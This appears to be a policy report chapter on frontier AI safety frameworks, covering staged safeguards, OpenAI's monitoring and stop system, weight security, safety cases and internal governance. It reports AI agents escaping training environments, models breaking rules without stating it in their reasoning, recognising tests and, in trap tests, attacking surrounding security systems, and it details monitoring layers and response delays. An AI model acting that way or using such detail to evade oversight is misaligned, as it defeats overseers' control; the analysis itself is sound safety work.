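When a model sets off an alert, staff need to know which safeguards to install. A company can name them in its framework in advance or choose them when the model arrives. Google may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a capability level, because it can't always foresee what will suit models beyond today's frontier. This avoids promising measures that turn out to be useless, but it leaves the "then" half of the conditional promise partly unspecified. The earlier alert calculation allowed two months to install safeguards, and a company that still has to design them will need longer.

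A framework can avoid this by specifying what the safeguards must achieve at each stage and leaving open how to build them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is a useful example because it goes through the stages in order.

### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

OpenAI uses four kinds of safeguard, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards check requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones, often using classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise them. Monitoring means watching for abnormal behaviour so that people can step in. If one kind fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or at least give a warning.

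The balance changes from stage to stage, and a model moves on only after a review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | How OpenAI checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | Groups of its strongest models keep trying to get out |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
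| Release | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of accounts | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

OpenAI puts isolation first in research because it doesn't think anyone can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The model may not have finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. Experiments can also be larger than anything the public will run; OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

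OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors every internal use that involves tools, because the Hugging Face breach showed that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

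In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Examining the actions matters because models often break rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, as AISI found in its cheating study. OpenAI also measures during training how easy a model is to monitor, which depends partly on whether it writes down any intention to cheat.

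How strict these safeguards are depends on thresholds. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber ability. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest isolation for Astra and for all cyber-related work. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the extra protection by more than three weeks.

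A model can do much more damage once it is deployed internally, because it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the new model behaves. It also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it will use for the public release. Employees who use its coding tool must normally turn on a feature that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI monitors especially for confidential data leaving the company.

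A framework should require a separate decision for each permission at this stage. A model that helps staff find old discussions has to read messages, but it doesn't need to send any outside the company or change the code that runs its own monitoring. Granting these permissions one at a time, after a period with no recorded problems, would make the change much less abrupt.

At release, the main new danger is a user who wants the model to cause harm. Classifiers can block a single request, but a user may spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests or several accounts. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for patterns across accounts afterwards. It also offers tiered access, which gives the public a restricted service and vetted specialists more of the model's ability. Cyber defenders get this access through its Daybreak programme and life scientists through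 Rosalind. Tiered access is a good answer to the complaint that safeguards keep useful knowledge from the people who protect everyone else, but the vetting then becomes a safeguard that needs testing.

### Stopping a model in time

Monitoring only helps if somebody can act on what it finds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, model output stops. This is the right default, even though an ordinary software fault could interrupt a lot of harmless research.

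The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model, and most of the delay may come before that. On 20 September, a research agent at OpenAI reached an outside service from its training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

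Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered the September alert, the agent should have stopped after about 50 minutes, but it ran for about three times that long. A written rule is therefore poor evidence of how fast a company will react.

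Even if everyone follows the rules, just over an hour can pass between OpenAI's system detecting worrying activity and that activity being stopped. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, the decision can take another 30 minutes, and the stop itself takes 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to bring the 35 seconds down to zero, but shortening the earlier steps could save far more time. It has already done this for the clearest danger by having the system halt the work automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

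A framework should therefore limit the total time from a model's first unauthorised action until the model is stopped. The company can set this limit by measuring how quickly the model does serious damage on practice networks, then hold unannounced drills to see whether staff meet it.

### Protecting the weights

Most of these safeguards protect people only while the developer runs the model, so they do nothing against a thief with a copy of the weights. The developer therefore has to secure the weights before training produces a dangerous model, when it may not yet know how capable the model will be.

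Adequate weight security is one of the few conditions that Google applies at every stage. A model that reaches one of Google's critical levels needs it even for further development.

The RAND scale that Google broadly follows has five levels, which describe the attackers a company should be able to keep out.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
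| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A model deployed internally has some of an insider's access, so from level 3 upwards the company should also ask whether the model could copy its own weights.

Companies usually check their security with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Google says it uses such tests to improve its infrastructure. But hired specialists can't reproduce a large state operation that lasts for years, so these tests are much stronger evidence that a company has reached level 2 or 3 than that it has reached level 5.

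Besides its exception for open releases, Google may accept security below the recommended level if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This is partly reasonable, because a thief who can steal an equally capable model elsewhere gains little from stealing Google's. But if every company reasoned this way, they could all stay at the same low level. A framework that allows this exception should at least require the company to state the security level it has reached.

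### From a list of safeguards to an argument

In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that all three set conditions for halting if safeguards were insufficient. Applying such a condition requires a way to tell whether safeguards are sufficient, and a list of safeguards doesn't provide one. A company could truthfully say "We use classifiers, monitoring and red-teaming" whether it stops 99% of attempted misuse or 40%.

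The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for getting from the list to a conclusion:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work, with third parties collecting or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

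The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The institute would turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. A company can satisfy the original rule by publishing it, but it needs evidence that its safeguards meet the requirement.

In the second step, the institute divides safeguards into three groups. Some stop a person with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some deny the person access, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as attackers learn. Maintenance safeguards are easy to leave out of a launch plan because nothing has gone wrong yet. The institute wrote its principles for misuse and excluded theft of the model's weights, but the same steps work for loss of control if the company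 treats the model as the possible attacker.

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had taken unauthorised actions. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Replaying real failures is a good method because nobody has to guess what a failure looks like, but it can only show that a safeguard handles problems the company already knows about. This test also relied on OpenAI's own judgement of severity.

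### A short safety case

A safety case combines these pieces into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a particular deployment context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe without internet access does not show that the same model is safe with access.

In a much simplified example with invented figures, a company wants to start a four-week reinforcement learning run on a model with strong cyber skills. The model could damage a computer system outside the company, and the company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of this during the run.

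| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model damages an outside system during the run is at most 1 in 1,000. |
| Scope | This model, these tools and this training cluster, for four weeks |
| First sub-claim | The chance that the model reaches the internet is at most 1%. |
| Evidence | Engineers inspected every outward connection. The company's strongest earlier models spent six weeks trying to get out and have not succeeded since the last repair. Security staff estimated what these checks could have missed. |
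| Second sub-claim | If the model gets out, the company stops it within five minutes at least 95% of the time. |
| Evidence | Staff staged 60 breaches without warning the people on duty, who stopped all of them in time. |
| Third sub-claim | The model can't do damage outside within five minutes. |
| Evidence | Its fastest successful attack on a practice network took 40 minutes. Testers repeat this weekly, because training is changing the model. |
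| Assumption most likely to fail | The company would stop a real breach as reliably as a staged one. |
| The case lapses if | The model gets a new tool, an attempt to get out succeeds, a drill takes more than five minutes, or the weekly test finds an attack that takes less than ten. |

If all three sub-claims are true, the risk is 1% × 5%, which is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. That is half what the company will accept. Sixty successful drills are just enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

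The multiplication is doubtful because it assumes that monitoring catches real breaches of the isolation at least as often as staged ones. Staff can only stage breaches they have thought of. A model that gets out has probably found a route they did not think of when they built the isolation, and they may have missed it when they built the monitoring too. If the company would stop only half of such breaches, the risk is 1% × 50%, or 1 in 200, which is five times too high.

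In July, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. In its September incident, the isolation failed but monitoring detected this within minutes. Two cases are too few to show how often isolation and monitoring would fail together.

The company has at least two options. It could ask people who have never seen the monitoring system to design the staged breaches, which would make the 95% figure more believable. Or it could assume that monitoring will catch only half of real breaches and strengthen the isolation until the chance of getting out is 0.2%, which brings the risk back to 1 in 1,000. A list of safeguards would be the same in all of these situations.

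### The forms that companies use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each ask for something like this, at different moments.

| Company | Document | When it is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Safety case | Before external deployment of a model at a critical level, and before high-risk internal deployment for AI research risks | One model and the risk whose level it reached |
| Anthropic | Risk report | Periodically | The risks from the company's models, the safeguards in place and an overall judgement |
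| OpenAI | Structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | The training run |

Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any model that reaches a tracked or critical level, and supplements this with a safety case at the critical levels. The remaining risk may be acceptable because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards keep the risk low. At the tracked level for evading oversight, Google can also argue that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to significant harm. This argument needs the most caution because it depends on how the model behaves in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

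Anthropic's risk reports cover several models together. A safety case for one model can miss dangers that come from combining models, such as when one writes code and another reviews it. A joint report is more likely to identify these dangers, and it can also cover models that only staff use. The reports also give outsiders specific claims to dispute. METR, for example, disputed Anthropic's August estimate of how much its own research had sped up.

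The drawback of periodic reports is that they can come too late. A company that needs a safety case for a decision has to wait until it is written, but a periodic report may come out weeks after the company began to use a model. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a report can also go out of date before the next one. Anthropic's promise to delay development would partly solve this problem, but only while the company is clearly ahead of its competitors.

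OpenAI's version comes earliest, at the training stage, which suits the kind of failure it had in 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sorts OpenAI's guidelines into technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company's own practices show why a training run needs all three. Isolation and Control Room are technical safeguards. The rule about pausing after 30 minutes is operational, and the September delay suggests that good technology can't make up for a slow response. Investigations belong in the case because a run that has already produced an unexplained breach is riskier than its list of safeguards suggests.

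Making a safety case is still more of an aim than a duty. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said in September that it was working on a framework to codify the practices. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. Until the company publishes that standard, outsiders can't tell how much evidence is enough.

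The three forms would work well together. A company could write a short safety case before each risky step and use a periodic report to check whether the cases still make sense together.

### Whether safety cases deserve the trust

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation. Their main advantage is that the developer must show that a system is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence counts against going ahead. In an ordinary test report, the same gap may go unnoticed. The developer must also write down the steps between the evidence and the conclusion, which makes it easier to spot mistakes in them, such as the doubtful multiplication above.

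Critics reply that people write safety cases to get permission for something they already want to do. In one example from aviation, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry under Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger it was supposed to find.

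An AI company with a launch date is at least as exposed to this. The authors of the case know which answer their colleagues are waiting for, and they choose which evidence to include. Several remedies would help:

- The company sets the pass marks before it sees the results.
- A second team writes the best case that the system is unsafe, and decision-makers read both.
- Third parties gather some of the evidence or assess it, and critics see the full justification, as the AI Security Institute recommends. The institute also suggests publishing a redacted version.

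Having a second team write the opposing case probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes a few people's time and gives them a professional reason to find flaws. It works only if they can see everything the first team saw.

The second criticism is that AI safety cases cannot be as rigorous as those in aviation. OpenAI largely concedes this and attributes it to the new complexity that emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer can test a wing until it breaks and use the result for every aircraft of that type for decades, but a developer's evidence about one model may not apply to its successor a few months later. Nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights, either.

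One remedy is to base the safety case on the parts that people understand best. Engineers know far more about networks and access controls than about a model's goals, so an argument that a model can't escape its network is easier to check than an argument that it wouldn't try. This approach has limits, because a model with strong cyber skills may search the network for weak points. A network's record against earlier models is therefore weak evidence about the next one, and the safety case needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early. Research may improve these methods, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that governments support both this research and a stronger group of third parties to check safety cases.

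Developers can also make narrower claims. If staff can't support a figure of 1 in 1,000 for a four-week run with many tools, they may be able to support it for a three-day run with none. They can then use what they learn in the next case. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold and used smaller-scale training to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

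## Who decides and who checks inside the company

A safety case concludes that work can go ahead, and somebody has to accept or reject that conclusion. A framework should assign four jobs: building the model, assessing its risk, deciding whether to go ahead, and checking afterwards whether everyone followed the procedure. A group that does more than one of these jobs will sometimes have to judge its own work.

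### The three lines model

Banks and other regulated companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the standard version. The first line is the staff who do the risky work, such as a bank's lenders. The second line sets limits for those staff and challenges their decisions, as a risk department does when it caps lending to one industry. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

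An AI company could apply the model like this:

| Role | Who | What they do for a release |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Training, product and engineering teams | Build the model and its safeguards, and report problems |
| Second line | Risk assessment team | Tests for dangerous abilities, challenges the safety case and recommends a decision |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive or a named deputy | Accepts or rejects the remaining risk in writing |
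| Third line | Internal audit | Looks for skipped tests, missing approvals and ignored alerts |
| Oversight | Safety committee of the board | Reads the audits and can reverse the decision |

Suppose an engineer cuts the budget for a cyber test from 50 million tokens to 5 million to save two days. The risk team should notice and reject the score. If it doesn't, an auditor can still find the mistake by comparing the planned budget with the logs, without judging how dangerous the model was. The auditor would then ask whether this had happened in other releases.

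Keeping a risk team independent is harder at an AI company than at a bank, because the people best able to test a frontier model are often the people who build it. Without their help, the risk team would write poor tests. Researchers can help design the tests, but someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch should decide whether the model passed.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The group can't block a release by withholding its advice, because the leadership can decide without that advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. These rules come from the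 April 2025 framework, which OpenAI has been rewriting.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, chief executive Sam Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. That made the committee more independent of the person whose decisions it reviews. But the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision, so the committee might not learn of a release until after it happens. The board could still withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, but it couldn't recall published weights.

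Leaving the decision to one executive makes it clear who is responsible and prevents a committee from stalling urgent work. Giving an advisory group a veto might also tempt the leadership to appoint more agreeable members. But the chief executive is under the most pressure to launch. A good compromise would be to let the chief executive overrule the group only after sending its objection to the board committee and waiting five working days.

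Anthropic gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of carrying out its policy. Under the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model could go ahead, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models, but his appointment meant that someone responsible for building them also helped approve them.

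The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the Trust to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also formally required regular briefings for the Trust. Approving the reviewers is useful because the company could otherwise choose lenient ones. But none of these changes lets the Trust stop a release. The Trust could eventually change the company's course by choosing different directors, but probably not in time to affect a launch planned for next week.

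Google added a governance section to its framework in version 3.1, also in April 2026. In it, the company says that it allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating risks across the organisation and has procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the section thin. Google does not specify who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

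| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate; the advisory group can only recommend | The board |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, deciding together | The board, through its general authority over the company |
| Google | Not specified | Not specified |

Google may have detailed internal procedures that it hasn't published. But New York's rules on internal governance will probably require it to publish more from January 2027.

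### What internal auditors would examine

The EU Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The paper found little evidence that existing outside checks covered a company's governance or its compliance with its own framework.

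They divide the work into three levels:

| Level | A question for the auditors | What they need to see | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | Test results, logs and sometimes the model itself | Quickly |
| Systems | Does monitoring catch a problem, and does anyone respond? | Procedures, interviews, incident records and logs | At a moderate pace |
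| Governance | Did the right person approve the release, with the right information? | Organisation charts, board minutes and interviews | Slowly |

Auditing governance is the cheapest of the three, but it can miss serious technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known flaws unrepaired, and attackers used them. Documents can also mislead auditors. Boeing had written procedures in the case of the 737 MAX, but it took audits of day-to-day work to show that staff systematically failed to follow them. Auditors at an AI company therefore need to interview staff and read incident records as well as the framework.

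Giving access to the model's weights and internal logs is harder, because each extra person with access increases the risk of theft. Companies can reduce this risk with secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited access to the private reasoning of two models. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't see the technical evidence say so and offer only limited assurance.

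In-house auditors know the company well and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may accuse the company of checking its own work. Auditors who have just moved from a safety team shouldn't examine controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company must share more secrets with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services.

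Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed team, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This seems right for a frontier developer, since its own auditors can handle the most sensitive material and the specialists can examine the most disputed questions. A smaller company could start with an outside firm. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from an outside firm to a mixed team and then to a largely in-house one.

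Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. A yearly audit is frequent enough for checking who approves releases, but much too infrequent for checking tests of dangerous abilities. At the present pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so last year's audit would describe tests of much weaker models. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and time horizons would grow by about 40% in that period. Automated checks of the test logs can cover some of the gap between audits.

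Anthropic's review of its own first year shows why the auditors should be independent. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and the longer interval may have been sensible, but it was judging its own lapse and relaxing the rule it had broken. An auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on how much the lapse mattered and whether to change the rule.

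### Signs that the checks are failing

One warning sign is that risk assessors report to an executive who is also responsible for research progress or product launches. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that one executive would run both. The merger could help safety staff influence a model early in training, when changes are easier. But the executive could also settle a dispute in favour of research before anyone independent heard about it, so safety staff in such a company need a direct route to the board.

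Reorganisation can also leave nobody responsible for the overall risk. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share offering, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

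OpenAI denied it had disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe senior staff working on separate subjects, so the dispute is mainly about whether they still form a team.

That matters less than whether someone combines the specialists' findings. Two specialists might each approve a model whose hacking skills and ability to work alone are dangerous mainly in combination. Having them report to one head of safety, Jain, is reasonable if Jain has the time and authority to assess the risks jointly. The framework should require that joint assessment and name the person who signs it.

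Launch deadlines put pressure on decisions as well as tests. OpenAI asks its advisory group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This can prevent needlessly broad restrictions, but an impatient manager could also quote it to argue against necessary ones. The board should ask how often the leadership decided before the assessment was complete, and how often it overruled the group. If the group has approved 40 releases in a row, its minutes should show whether the teams are fixing problems early or the group has stopped objecting.

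### Protecting staff who object

Staff may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

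The researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. They said the company's handling of the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has good reason to punish leaks, especially when secrets could help someone steal a dangerous model. But even a justified dismissal can silence other staff if they don't know what they're allowed to say. The framework should therefore list what staff may share with outside evaluators and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The board committee should also review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect. OpenAI has since begun placing outside assessors inside the company, and its *Our first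 phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for their discussions with employees.

Companies also need a channel for reporting breaches of the framework. Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy for this. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, which helps them notice breaches they could report. Anthropic updated its policy on reporting and retaliation in early 2026. The new version has more reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who have doubts but aren't ready to accuse a colleague.

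California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It also forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they do not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A company can fill both gaps by extending its own policy to all staff and contractors and by stating which evaluators they may approach.

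### A sample decision record

A written record makes it much harder to hide an objection or invent a reason for a decision afterwards. OpenAI promises in its legal framework to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Dissenters should also add their objections to the record in their own words, before they know the decision.

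In this example, an imaginary company is deciding whether to release a model with strong cyber skills. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | May we release the model to the public on 1 March, with a tool that lets it run code? |
| Evidence on ability | The model broke into 5 of 20 well-defended test networks without help. Our alert level is 4 and our threshold is 10. The score was still rising at the largest token budget, so 5 is a minimum. |
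| Assessors' estimates | Before discussing the case, the assessors put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at between 3% and 20%. We treat anything above 5% as a crossing. |
| Evidence on safeguards | Outside testers made 600 independent attempts to get past the classifiers, and all failed. We have not finished a planned three-week attack by a specialist team. |
| Dissent | Head of cyber testing: "We should wait for the three-week attack. None of the 600 attempts lasted more than a day." Head of product: "The public should get the code tool too. A rival's public model scores 6." |
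| Recommendation | The safety group voted 4 to 1 to release the model but restrict the code tool. |
| Decision | On 19 February the chief executive accepted the recommendation. The public gets the model without the code tool. Security teams that we have vetted get both. |
| Conditions | The approval lapses if anyone gets past the classifiers, if new methods raise the score to 8, or if we give the model another tool. The security officer on duty may suspend access without asking permission. |
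| Power to reverse | The board's safety committee received this record on 19 February and may stop the release before or after launch. |
| Review date | 22 March, after the three-week attack ends. If we don't have the results by then, we suspend the code tool until we do. |

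## Slowing part of the work without stopping research

In the sample decision record, the company released its model but withheld one tool from the public. Many safety decisions can be partial in this way, because the danger often comes from one use of a model, which the developer can stop while other work goes on. If a framework offers only "continue" and "halt", caution requires stopping all the work, so managers will look for reasons to continue.

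### Measures short of a full stop

A framework could offer these measures, ending with a full stop for one model:

| Measure | When to use it | What it costs | What the developer must show before ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | The main danger is misuse, and the safeguards can't yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones | Users lose some abilities, and false alarms interrupt their work | Outside testers get past the safeguards no more often than the agreed rate |
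| Delay release | Tests or safeguards are unfinished | Lost sales, and the good the model would have done in the meantime | The safety case for release is complete |
| Hold one training run | The run may produce abilities that present safeguards can't contain | A later next model, and computing time unless other work can use it | Smaller runs show that the safeguards work and the model behaves as intended |
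| Pause one type of workload | An incident or test exposes a flaw in systems that many projects share | Many researchers have to wait, including some who study safety | Engineers have repaired the flaw, and the strongest available models can't get past the repair |
| Stop all work on a model | The company can't contain the model even in research | Most of the progress on that model | A safety case covers each activity that restarts |

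The right measure depends on where the danger is. If a model might break out of a research cluster, restricting public access will not help. Pausing a training run does not protect people from a model already on sale, so a company may need several measures at once.

Safety and defensive work should continue during any pause. Otherwise the pause only postpones the problem, because nobody produces the evidence needed to end it. The drawback is that the dangerous model keeps running for some purposes. Managers may also apply the exception too broadly, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Staff should therefore approve each project individually, after its team has shown that it meets the same security requirements as any other work.

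### How OpenAI slowed work on Astra

OpenAI used most of these measures in the summer of 2026, in response to two problems. One was the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. The other came in early August, when a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's programming and hacking skills. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level.

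| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running where they could execute code or use tools with internet access; paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
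| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level; was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy, including some training for Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later it described the pause as following the breach, although the pause looks like a response to the Astra finding.

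Engineers used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and extend monitoring. Fairly soon, they restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could restart. Safety and alignment work moved to the new secure environments first. Giving this work priority was better than exempting it from the controls, because a safety experiment on a model with strong cyber skills can also go wrong.

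By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of that material in training, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

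Astra came out two days after this announcement, going by the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI planned to give its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might only have to review the flagged action, but a task running through another company's software would stop.

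### Whether the evidence justified restarting

OpenAI was relying on smaller training runs for the evidence it needed to go ahead with its largest run. On 28 August it restarted what was presumably that largest run. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give pass marks for those requirements or results from the smaller runs.

The post does include results for Astra. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the breach and added traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

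The trap test is useful because it copies a real failure. But OpenAI did not say how many times it ran the test, and even 60 attempts without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. A capable model might also recognise the trap. The held run was for future versions of Astra, which may not behave like the version that passed.

There was another failure on 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, when a research agent got out of a training environment and reached an outside service. It is unclear whether the agent belonged to the restarted run, but the August work was supposed to secure training environments.

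### What the framework caused and what OpenAI improvised

The framework probably sped up OpenAI's response to Astra. The company had described the Critical level in advance, and it announced restrictions the day after concluding that it could not rule that level out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

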